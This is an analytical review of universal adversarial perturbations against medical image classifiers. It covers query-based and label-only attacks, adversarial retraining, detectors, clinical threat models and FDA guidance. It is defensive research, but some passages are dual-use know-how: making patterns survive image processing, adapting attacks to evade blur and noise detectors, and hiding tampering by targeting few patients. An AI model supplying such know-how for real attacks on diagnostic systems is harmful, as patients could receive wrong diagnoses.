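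Another way to save queries is to fix the style of the pattern. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses Perlin noise, a cloudy texture from computer graphics with only a few adjustable settings. The search for the best settings converged within 100 queries, and the resulting patterns fooled Inception V3 on at least 70% of ImageNet images. If each query measures the fooling rate on a few hundred images, the search would still need only tens of thousands of classifications. This looks like the most promising shortcut for attacking a medical classifier, although it gives the attacker little control over the resulting diagnosis.

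### When the model returns only a label

All of these searches rely on confidence scores, except possibly the one with Perlin noise. Koga and Takemoto defend the assumption that the scores are available by arguing that doctors need them to decide whether to trust a prediction. A developer could still withhold the scores, and an attacker then couldn't detect small improvements that change no label.

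Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, found a way to recover a smooth measure of progress. For a direction $\theta$ of length 1, they look for the smallest distance that changes a chosen share $p$ of the labels:

$$h(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\ \hat{k}(x_i+\lambda\theta)\neq\hat{k}(x_i)\ \text{for at least a share } p \text{ of the images}\Big\}.$$

A binary search over $\lambda$ finds this distance from labels alone. The algorithm then makes small random changes to $\theta$, measures how the distance changes, and moves towards directions that shorten it. It was demonstrated only on a small CIFAR-10 network.

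*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) scaled label-only attacks up to ImageNet. In each round, the attack tests the pattern with a diagonal stripe added and with it subtracted, and keeps whichever version changes more labels. With 500 images and 1,000 rounds, this takes about a million queries. The patterns had twice the $L_2$ norm of those in the original ImageNet experiments and fooled VGG16 on 77% of images, ResNet50 on 41% and GoogLeNet on 35%.

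The queries may have contributed less than these figures suggest. Wu and colleagues also tested each pattern on the other networks, and four of the five were fooled more often by another network's pattern than by their own. The pattern made with VGG16's labels, for example, had a fooling rate of 43% on ResNet50. Diagonal stripes may disturb convolutional networks in general, in which case an attacker could compute the pattern without querying the target. A random arrangement of stripes would have been a useful control.

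Label-only attacks have come to need fewer queries since 2022, but not when the pattern must be both faint and universal. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs 100 images and up to 50,000 queries. Its average success rate on two commercial image-recognition services was 74%, but its pattern is a visible patch that covers up to 5% of the image, which a radiologist would notice at once. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs even fewer label queries and was also tested on commercial services, but it makes a separate perturbation for each image.

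Recent work on gradient-free optimisation uses universal perturbations mostly as a test problem. *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (2025) compares algorithms on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 by their success rate for a given number of queries. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) looks for one pattern that works on all images of a single class. Both methods use confidence scores, and neither paper's universal attack targets a medical classifier.

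## Whether retraining on universal perturbations protects a classifier

The simplest defence is adversarial retraining, in which developers train a model further on perturbed images with their correct labels. Hirano and colleagues tried it on the smaller COVID-Net model in their 2020 study and on the three Inception V3 classifiers in their 2021 study. Retraining greatly weakened some attacks, but a newly computed perturbation could still make the skin-lesion and chest X-ray classifiers fail.

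### Five rounds of retraining

Both studies followed a recipe that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tried on everyday photographs. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute ten universal perturbations against the current model from the clean training images.
2. Leave a random half of the training images clean, and add one of the ten patterns, chosen at random, to each of the others.
3. Train the model on this mixed set for five more epochs, or passes through the images.
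4. Compute a new pattern against the updated model.
5. Add the new pattern to the test images and measure its success.

Hirano and colleagues ran five rounds, which takes 55 runs of the attack loop for each model.

In the original experiments on photographs, one round of retraining lowered the fooling rate on VGG-F only from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round it was 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

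The table gives the medical results for non-targeted attacks. Each fooling rate is a percentage, measured with a pattern computed against the model as it stood at that point.

| Classifier | Before | After five rounds | Remaining errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.2 | 82.1 | most lesions labelled melanoma |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7 | 46.7 | most X-rays labelled normal |
| OCT scans | 70.2 | 13.1 | about 40% of healthy scans labelled macular edema |
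| COVID-Net Small | 87.4 | 22.1 | 45% of non-COVID pneumonia images misclassified |

Retraining lowered the chest X-ray classifier's fooling rate by 35 points but did not protect it. The retrained model assigned nearly every perturbed image to one class, and doing so for every image gives a fooling rate of 50% on this balanced test set. Before retraining, the perturbation swapped the two diagnoses. Afterwards, healthy children mostly kept their correct label, but the model could have missed up to about 250 of the 270 pneumonia cases. Retraining would have done little or nothing to hinder an attacker who wanted to hide pneumonia.

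On skin lesions, retraining mainly changed the class to which the model assigned perturbed images. The dominant class was actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease after the third round, benign keratosis after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. An attacker could therefore make the model miss most melanomas after four rounds, but would cause false melanoma diagnoses after five. Each round seems to have protected the model against perturbations in one direction but not in others.

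The OCT classifier improved most, but after retraining it still got 13% of the test set wrong. Healthy scans make up a quarter of the test set, and the model misclassified 40% of them, which accounts for about ten of the 13 percentage points. It therefore still recognised most diseased eyes. But in a screening clinic, where most eyes are healthy, far more than 13% of the results would be wrong.

### Targeted attacks and the size of the pattern

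Retraining worked better against targeted patterns. On OCT scans and chest X-rays, the success rates of patterns aimed at neovascularisation and pneumonia fell from about 95% to the baselines of 25% and 50%. For melanoma, the rate fell from about 95% to 30%, still above the 10% baseline. Under attack, the retrained skin-lesion model still labelled 30% of ordinary moles as melanoma, or about 600 moles, nearly twice the number of real melanomas in the test set.

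Hirano and colleagues report that retraining COVID-Net reduced the success rate of patterns aimed at COVID-19 from 84.0% to 16.5%. They write that the retrained model classified almost all COVID-19 images correctly and mistook 15% of the other pneumonia images for COVID-19. These results are inconsistent, because a success rate of 16.5% means that the model classified 38 images as COVID-19. If 15 of those showed other kinds of pneumonia, at most 23 of the 31 COVID-19 images were classified correctly.

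The size of the patterns could explain much of why retraining seemed to work better against targeted attacks than non-targeted ones. The targeted patterns were half the size of the non-targeted ones, except on OCT scans, where retraining worked well against both. Among the non-targeted attacks, retraining also helped least on skin lesions, where the pattern was strongest in grey levels, and most on OCT scans, where it was faintest. Retraining the same classifier against patterns of several sizes would test this explanation.

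All the targeted patterns in these experiments were designed to make the classifier report a disease, so the results concern false alarms. Patterns that target "normal" or "mole" can hide disease, and resistance to one target does not guarantee resistance to another.

### Old patterns and new ones

Hirano and colleagues computed a new pattern after each round because a model can become immune to an old pattern and remain just as easy to attack. The four-pixel pneumonia model shows how. The pattern $v=(-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1)$ lowered all of its scores by 0.8. Suppose that retraining changes the weights to $w'=(2,-1,-2,1)$ and the constant to $b'=-0.1$. The old pattern now has no effect, since

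$$w'\cdot v=-0.2-0.1+0.2+0.1=0 .$$

An attacker with the new weights can compute $v'=(-0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$, which is no larger than $v$ and lowers every score by 0.6.

| Image | Clean score after retraining | With the old pattern | With the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, pneumonia | 0.3, pneumonia | −0.3, normal |
| B | 0.1, pneumonia | 0.1, pneumonia | −0.5, normal |
| C | −0.1, normal | −0.1, normal | −0.7, normal |
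| D | −0.4, normal | −0.4, normal | −1.0, normal |

After retraining, the fooling rate is zero with the old pattern, which makes the defence look perfect, but it is still 50% with the new one, the same as before retraining.

Mukherjee and colleagues appear to have used the weaker test on their fundus classifiers. They retrained each of the seven networks on its own pattern and then tested it on all seven patterns. They describe reusing the patterns they had already generated and report none computed against the retrained networks. The table gives quadratic kappa, their measure of agreement with the clinicians' grades, before and after retraining.

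| Network | Own pattern | Average under the other six patterns | Lowest score after retraining (source of the pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.75 (EfficientNet-B4) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.27 → 0.83 | 0.40 → 0.69 | 0.59 (ResNet18) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.13 → 0.82 | 0.39 → 0.68 | 0.18 (ResNet18) |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.41 → 0.85 | 0.19 → 0.75 | 0.59 (ResNet18) |
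| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 → 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.75 | 0.66 (ConvNeXt-Tiny) |
| RegNet | 0.42 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.59 (ConvNeXt-Tiny) |
| ResNet18 | 0.44 → 0.83 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.71 (DenseNet121) |

The recovery under a network's own pattern means little, because the network had just trained on that pattern. The six results under other networks' patterns are more informative, because the network had not trained on those. DenseNet121, for example, went from 0.155 to 0.816 under EfficientNet-B4's pattern. The exception is EfficientNet-B0 under ResNet18's pattern, where kappa only rose from 0.176 to 0.177, so retraining on one pattern evidently doesn't always protect against another.

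These results apply to an attacker who reuses a pattern made for another network. They don't show how well the retrained networks resist an attacker who has their weights and computes a new pattern. An old pattern fits the old weights, so any further training might weaken it, even on clean images, and the results include no control for this. Retraining a second copy of each network on clean images only would show how much of the gain comes from the perturbed ones.

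Even the new patterns in Hirano and colleagues' studies were not the strongest possible. If retraining moved images away from the boundaries, the loop's fixed step may have become too short for images to reach the boundaries. The rates after retraining, including the 13.1% on OCT scans, may therefore overstate the protection.

### What the retraining left untested

Hirano and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers only against universal patterns of the same size and norm as those used in retraining, so their results don't show whether the classifiers would resist larger patterns. Image-specific attacks might still work, because a model could learn to ignore the crude cues in universal patterns and stay sensitive to fainter features.

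Accuracy on clean test images did not change in either study, but those images came from the same collections as the training images. Accuracy might fall at a hospital with different scanners and patients. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, treat worse generalisation as a known drawback of adversarial training and vary the size of the perturbations during training to reduce it.

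Experiments on non-medical images suggest that the recipe could be improved. In each round, the medical studies trained the classifier on the ten newest patterns, so it might lose its robustness to earlier ones. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) compares the recipe with a version by Perolat and colleagues, which adds one new pattern at a time and draws from all the patterns computed so far.

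*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes a method that needs no universal patterns at all. It starts from the observation that a universal perturbation lets a few features dominate the deeper layers of a network. If $p_k$ is the share of a layer's activity that belongs to unit $k$, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

is low when a few units dominate. The method alters clean images to lower this entropy, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. Across seven networks, the average targeted success rate, leaving out images already in the target class, fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, at a cost of about two points of clean accuracy. Retraining on ten ready-made patterns left a rate of 22.3% on six of these networks. The main results, however, use patterns made for the networks before the repair, so they have the same weakness as the fundus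 results.

### Recent defences and attackers who adapt

The most thorough recent test on medical images used tissue slides. Wang and colleagues first blurred the images before passing them to the models, which removed fine detail and most of the perturbation, and largely restored accuracy on all seven pathology models. They then recomputed the perturbation with the blur included in the calculation. The new perturbation survived the blur, and accuracy dropped sharply on the source model and substantially on the other six. Blurring also removes detail that pathologists need for a diagnosis, so it would be a poor defence even if attackers did not adapt to it.

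The second defence, robustness tokens, adds trained inputs to a transformer alongside the pieces of the image. It failed even against the old pattern. On UNI2-h, accuracy under attack rose only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and on Prov-GigaPath it fell from 48.7% to 10.0%. Both models performed about as well as before on clean images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate network that detects the perturbation. The smaller of two versions caught 99.7% of perturbed image patches and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. A universal pattern should be especially easy to detect on a whole slide, because the detector would flag nearly every patch. The laboratory would then scan the glass slide again. If the new scan is clean, someone probably altered the digital file. If not, scanning a known clean slide would show whether the fault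 lies in the scanner or the patient's slide. But Wang and colleagues report no attack designed to evade the detector, and an attacker with a copy of it could account for it when calculating the perturbation, as they did for the blur.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no training. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the model's score changes by more than a set threshold. The noise is expected to disrupt a delicate adversarial perturbation but hardly affect the score of a clean image. Across three architectures and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, fundus photographs and brain scans), the detector flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude failed attacks and images the model had misclassified before the attack. With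 both included, the detection rate for one chest X-ray model was 86.1%.

All of those attacks were image-specific, and the iterative ones stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, which leaves an image just across the boundary, where a little noise can push it back. A universal perturbation probably pushes many images well past the boundary because it is not fitted to each one, so the detector may catch fewer of them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack that survives noise is hard to create, but they did not try to make one. An attacker could try adding random noise to the training images at every step of the loop, which would favour patterns that still work when the detector adds its own noise.

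## Whether universal perturbations make clinical systems easier to attack

Hirano and colleagues concluded in 2021 that medical image classifiers are "easier to deceive" than earlier work had assumed. Their reason is that an attacker can use a single pattern on every image, which lowers the cost of an attack. High fooling rates alone don't establish this. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

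1. One computation serves every image, which saves the attacker work.
2. The attacker does not have to see a patient's image in advance.
3. The attacker has the model that the clinic uses, or a good substitute.
4. The pattern reaches the model intact.
5. The attacker can change the pixels and has no simpler way to falsify the result.
6. Nobody notices.

Hirano and colleagues argue for the first two and discuss access to the model at some length. They say only one thing about detection, which is that the patterns are too small to disturb the data much. They assume that the attacker can change the pixels and that the pattern reaches the model intact.

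"Easier" implies a comparison with image-specific perturbations. Only the first two premises describe an advantage of universal perturbations. The other four must hold for any attack that uses a faint perturbation, so they affect the comparison only if one kind of perturbation satisfies them better than the other.

### One computation for every image

Hirano and colleagues' claim that image-specific attacks are difficult because of their "high computational costs" is mostly wrong for an attacker with the model's weights. Every step of the loop in their own algorithm is a fast-gradient-sign step, which takes one gradient at one image, and the same calculation with a longer step is a complete image-specific attack. Bortsova and colleagues' one-step attack on fundus photographs seriously reduced classifier performance.

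A universal pattern takes more computation to produce than an image-specific perturbation. For chest X-rays, the loop made up to 15 passes through 1,800 images, so it could compute up to 27,000 gradients, enough for one-step attacks on 27,000 separate X-rays. The maximum is 105,000 gradients for skin lesions and 117,600 for OCT scans. The true figures are lower because the loop skips images that the pattern already fools. Even if an image-specific attack took ten steps per image, the universal pattern might not save computation until the attacker had used it on 2,700 X-rays. But a graphics card computes one of these gradients in a fraction of a second, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop an attacker from using either method.

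The main advantage of a universal perturbation for an attacker is that it can be computed beforehand. Adding the finished pattern takes one addition per pixel value and no model, so it suits an attacker who can alter an image but can't run a neural network at that point. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) assume an attacker who doesn't know the inputs in advance and can only add a fixed signal to them, for example with a sticker on a camera. They regard image-specific attacks as unrealistic in such settings, but point out that a universal pattern is less effective than an image-specific one of the same size.

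Universal perturbations do make clinical systems easier to attack, but they save little effort unless the attacker cannot compute anything during the attack. An attacker who has only the model's outputs needs millions of queries to find a universal perturbation, so whether it saves effort depends on how many images they want to alter.

### Patients the attacker has never seen

This is the best supported of the six premises. Hirano and colleagues' patterns worked on test images not used to compute them, and Minagi and colleagues' patterns worked on medical images despite being computed from everyday photographs.

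Hirano and colleagues also claim that attackers can work "without consideration of data distribution", which is too strong because their test images came from the same collections as their training images. They did not show that a pattern would work on another hospital's scans. The mix of classes may also have affected what the patterns did. They suspect that their non-targeted pattern caused most skin lesions to be classified as one of two rare classes because the dataset was imbalanced.

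Not having to see the image helps some attackers more than others. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) retell two hypothetical cases from a 2019 article by Finlayson and colleagues in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-disease classifiers. In one, an insurer has to pay for an operation whenever a patient's photographs meet the official criteria. It adds faint noise to photographs that are only slightly positive so that it pays for fewer operations. In the other, an eye doctor puts a universal pattern on a camera lens, and another company's software then labels every photograph as positive, although nobody has edited the files.

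The insurer already has the photographs, so it could compute a separate perturbation for each one. Only the doctor needs a pattern that works on photographs not yet taken. A pattern that succeeds on 95% of images fails on one patient in 20, and the doctor can't tell beforehand which one. An attacker with both the image and the model can avoid this uncertainty by checking that the attack works before using it.

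### Access to the model

COVID-Net fully meets this premise because its developers published the weights and the training data. Hirano and colleagues chose it partly for that reason and say that such open-source software is easy to attack. They also say that COVID-Net was unusual, because most medical systems based on deep networks had been closed. Koga and Takemoto likewise say that clinical systems generally run under black-box conditions. The strongest attacks therefore apply directly to open research models but not to most commercial products.

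In the COVID-Net paper, published on 17 December 2020, Hirano and colleagues argued that closed systems may be vulnerable too, because a universal perturbation made on one network can mislead another. They cited the original ImageNet work as evidence. Three weeks later, the same group reported little or no transfer between networks on OCT scans and chest X-rays, which weakens the argument for those images. The argument is stronger for skin lesions and perhaps for fundus photographs.

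In that second paper, Hirano and colleagues give different reasons for considering secrecy unrealistic. Medical images are scarce, so institutions have to collaborate, and developers usually start from a few public networks such as VGG, ResNet and Inception. But hospitals can pool images without publishing the trained weights. An attacker who knew that a product started from Inception V3 would have fewer substitutes to choose from, but would still need the perturbation to transfer between two networks trained differently. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred less well than image-specific ones even when the two networks differed only in their random starting weights. An attacker who has to rely on a substitute may therefore do better with image-specific perturbations, which counts against the claim that universality makes attacks easier.

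Commercial products may also not be single networks of the usual kind. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who computed image-specific perturbations for fundus photographs on one convolutional network and tested them on two other systems. Accuracy fell by 45% on a second convolutional network but by only 0.6% on a hybrid system, which bases its decision on the individual lesions it detects. The experiment shows that a substitute can be a poor guide to a product with a different design. It doesn't show that hybrid systems are safe, because the perturbations were computed on a different network.

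A closed product built on an open foundation model, as in Wang and colleagues' attack on tissue classifiers, would be an easier target. If the developer left the foundation model's weights unchanged, the attacker would already have most of the product.

The premise therefore holds for open models. For closed products, it is unproven on X-rays and OCT scans and plausible on colour images.

### Whether the pattern arrives intact

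In the medical experiments, images went to the model without further processing after the attack. Hirano and colleagues resized all images to 299 by 299 pixels to fit the networks, then added patterns of the same dimensions. *U-SimBA*, the published code for Koga and Takemoto's black-box attack, follows the same order, with one command to prepare the images and the next to run the attack on them. Hirano and colleagues report no test in which they resized, compressed or cropped an image, or adjusted its contrast, after adding the pattern.

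An image in a hospital usually goes through more steps. A digital X-ray can be thousands of pixels wide, the archive may compress it, and the diagnostic software has to shrink it to the network's input size. A pattern added to the stored file would go through all the later steps with the image.

A little algebra shows what those steps do to the pattern. Resizing, rotating, shifting, cropping and blurring all compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights that don't depend on the image. If $T$ stands for any of these operations, then

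$$T(x+v)=T(x)+T(v),$$

so the model receives the processed image plus a processed pattern. The processed image is unlikely to be a problem, because developers train classifiers to tolerate such changes. Hirano and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on images rotated by up to 5 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the height and width. What matters is whether $T(v)$ still fools the model.

Adjusting contrast by a factor $\alpha$ and brightness by an amount $\beta$ has a milder effect:

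$$\alpha(x+v)+\beta=(\alpha x+\beta)+\alpha v .$$

The pattern's strength is proportional to the contrast, and the change in brightness doesn't affect it. JPEG compression and methods that adjust contrast separately in each region of an image don't follow either formula, so their effect has to be measured.

#### How altered patterns performed on photographs

Xu and Singh used everyday photographs to measure how well a universal perturbation works after it has been altered. They computed a standard perturbation for Inception V3 from 2,000 ImageNet images, and it fooled the network on 95.5% of 1,000 test images. They then made 738 randomly altered copies of the perturbation, added each one to the unaltered images, and measured the fooling rate again.

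They also designed patterns to survive such changes. Their algorithm randomly alters the pattern while computing it and optimises the average result, so that the pattern doesn't rely too much on any single alignment with the image. The table compares these robust patterns with the standard one, with all figures in percentages.

| Random changes to the pattern | Standard: average fooling rate | Standard: copies with a rate above 60% | Robust: average fooling rate | Robust: copies with a rate above 60% |
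|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 16.3 | 0 | 81.3 | 93.2 |
| Shift up to 2 pixels each way | 52.6 | 35.9 | 85.4 | 97.1 |
| Scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5°, slight contrast and brightness changes | 44.9 | 22.3 | 82.2 | 96.1 |
| Rotation up to 10°, shift up to 2 pixels, slight shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness changes | 13.6 | 0 | 75.3 | 86.4 |

Shifting the standard pattern by at most two pixels nearly halved its average fooling rate. Software that crops each image slightly differently before resizing it could easily move a pattern by more than that. Mukherjee and colleagues, for instance, cropped the black borders from their fundus photographs before scaling them.

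The tests provide little evidence about the effects of contrast and brightness. The contrast never changed by more than 5%, and by the formula above, the pattern's strength changes by the same percentage. So nearly all of the damage in the last two rows must come from the changes in geometry.

When unaltered, the robust patterns did slightly worse than the standard pattern. The one computed for the combination in the last row fooled the network on 91.3% of images, about four percentage points fewer. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the pattern will be altered. Xu and Singh computed one pattern with a generic mix of changes to its shape, colours and spatial frequencies, and 73.3% of its copies still had fooling rates above 60% after JPEG compression. A pattern computed to withstand only simulated fog stayed above 60% in only 3.9% of cases, so the variety of the mix seems to matter.

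#### What this means for medical images

None of these experiments used medical images. The closest medical evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' work on tissue slides, where blurring removed most of a standard pattern's effect, but a pattern computed to withstand blurring still worked.

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski repeat a counterargument from Finlayson and colleagues that medical imaging is highly standardised, so an attack on a fundus photograph doesn't have to work from many angles and in different light, as an attack on a self-driving car does. This is a fair point about how clinics take the pictures, but it doesn't cover how software processes them afterwards. If the processing steps followed a standard sequence, an attacker who knew it could allow for them.

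An attacker who changes the image just before it enters the network can expect the published medical patterns to work as reported. This is doubtful for a pattern added at any earlier stage, and the ImageNet results suggest that a standard pattern would lose much of its effect if its alignment changed. Robust patterns would probably avoid this problem. Universality may even help, because Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations tolerated shifts better than image-specific ones.

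### Whether a perturbation is the easiest way to falsify a result

Someone who can alter the pixels of a medical image often has easier ways to corrupt a diagnosis than an adversarial perturbation, universal or not. An intruder in a hospital's image archive could attach one patient's scan to another patient's record, and an intruder with access to the results could change the diagnosis itself. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model or depends on fooling rates, transfer or image processing.

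A perturbation makes more sense for someone who supplies images honestly most of the time and does not control the software that reads them, such as a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer. Hirano and colleagues mention insurance fraud and the manipulation of drug and device approvals as motives. If such a person submitted another patient's image instead, an auditor might notice that it didn't match earlier scans, but a perturbed image still shows the right patient. In a borderline case, a wrong result from the software may also look like an honest difference of opinion. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski report Finlayson and colleagues' view that the correct diagnosis is often open to dispute, and that experts would struggle to judge how much someone had influenced such cases.

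But a clinic that submits images already has them. If it also has the model, it can compute a separate perturbation for each image, as the insurer in the earlier example could. These motives make adversarial perturbations in general more plausible, but they give no particular reason to use universal ones.

The pattern on the lens, by contrast, needs no access to files. It could work only with cameras, so it might apply to fundus photographs and skin lesions but not to chest X-rays. None of the published attacks on these classifiers has tested it on medical equipment. Xu and Singh wanted their patterns to survive real-world use but had no equipment to print transparent stickers at high resolution, so they tested them only in simulation. They cite earlier researchers who made a sticker for a camera lens that changed a classifier's answer from one chosen class to another. That sticker was a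 small grid of dots, far simpler than a pattern with a separate value for every pixel. A film on a lens is also out of focus, and blurring tends to remove a pattern's fine detail.

This premise is weak for intruders, who have simpler methods, but reasonable for people who produce images for work. It favours universal patterns over image-specific ones only when the attacker has access to the camera but not the files.

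### Whether anyone would notice

People could notice either the universal pattern in the image or its effect on the diagnoses. There is little evidence on whether they would notice the pattern, because no study has tested whether doctors see such patterns in ordinary work.

If an attacker applied the same perturbation to every patient's image, the clinic would see from the diagnoses that something was wrong, even without statistical analysis. At a perturbation size of 2%, both COVID-Net models classified almost every X-ray as COVID-19.

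The usual reply is that the attacker can apply the pattern to chosen patients only. Suppose that a clinic takes 200 chest X-rays a month and that 20% show pneumonia. It expects 40 cases, and the number varies by chance from month to month with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times 0.2\times 0.8}\approx 5.7 .$$

An attacker who hides 95% of the cases reduces the count from 40 to 2, nearly seven standard deviations below normal, but hiding five cases reduces it only to 35, well within the usual variation.

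The reply works, but it weakens the case for universal patterns because five image-specific perturbations take almost no time to compute. An attacker who alters more images saves more time with a universal pattern but is also more likely to be caught. The exception is again someone who can't compute a perturbation on the spot, such as the doctor with the patterned lens, who could take the pattern off between patients.

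Repeated use also exposes the pattern itself. Hirano and colleagues say that universal perturbations are difficult to detect because they are so small that they hardly affect the distribution of the data. That may be true of a single image. But every perturbed image contains the same pattern, so averaging many images brings it out. Suppose that the value of a given pixel varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. In the difference between the averages of $N$ recent images and $N$ clean ones, the chance variation is only

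$$50\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} .$$

With 1,000 images in each group, this comes to 2.2 grey levels. The chest X-ray patterns had a root-mean-square size of 5.5, so one of them would stand out. With ten images in each group, the variation is 22 grey levels, which hides the pattern. Image-specific perturbations would largely cancel out in the average because they differ between images.

How soon a person would notice the wrong diagnoses depends on how the clinic uses the software. A radiologist who reads every X-ray would see the pneumonia that the classifier missed. In its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that users are less likely to notice a change in a device's performance if the device is part of a highly automated process with little human involvement. The FDA is mainly concerned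 here with gradual changes in patients and data, but the same reasoning applies to an attack. A plan for monitoring a device after its sale would help, and the FDA suggests that such plans cover shifts and corruption in the input data. But it generally does not require manufacturers to submit one for devices that take the most common route to the US market, which requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to an existing one.

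An attacker could therefore go unnoticed for a long time in an automated service by targeting a few patients, but probably not by using one pattern on every patient.

### What the US regulator asks of manufacturers

The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft lists "model evasion" as a threat, in which an attacker crafts or modifies inputs to make a model misclassify them. This description covers both universal and image-specific perturbations. Other listed threats include data poisoning, or tampering with the training data, and model stealing, in which an attacker replicates the model. A stolen copy would give the attacker a close substitute for a product whose model isn't public.

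The draft asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing addresses these risks, and it requires at least penetration testing and fuzz testing. Penetration testing, in which the tester tries to break in, is relevant to the attacker's access to images and models. Fuzz testing, in which the tester feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, is a poor check for adversarial perturbations because random disturbances are rarely adversarial. The random controls in the 2021 study showed that a classifier could do well in a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

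The FDA also wants developers to describe each model, including any pretrained network they started from, in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. This description goes to the regulator, not the public, but anyone who obtained it would know a good deal about how to build a substitute.

None of this is binding, because the document is a draft marked "not for implementation", and the final version would also contain only recommendations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA made finalizing the draft one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027. The draft was then 21 months old. FDA has updated its general security guidance faster. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued as final guidance on 3 February 2026, replaced a version from June 2025.

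*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a 2025 document from AAMI, the US association and standards body for medical instrumentation. The document lists 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning, including adversarial evasion, defined as crafted inputs that cause misclassifications while the device is running.

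### The incident record

Regulators consider such attacks possible, but their interest is not evidence that anyone has carried one out. The experiments on chest X-ray, skin-lesion and retinal classifiers used researchers' own copies of the models and public image collections. The insurer and eye doctor that Finlayson and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

People in the industry disagree about whether anyone has observed a real cyberattack on the AI in a medical device. Participants debated the question in Innolitics' *10x Coffee Talk*, a discussion of the FDA's draft hosted by a medical software consultancy, and some thought the concerns might be overstated or theoretical. An informal discussion is weak evidence either way, and this one concerned attacks on AI in general rather than universal perturbations.

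The lack of a well-known attack is not very reassuring, because a careful one would be hard to tell from ordinary error. In the 2021 study, Inception V3 misclassified 12.3% of the skin lesions when the images were unaltered, so a few more wrong answers would give a clinic little reason to search its images for a hidden pattern.
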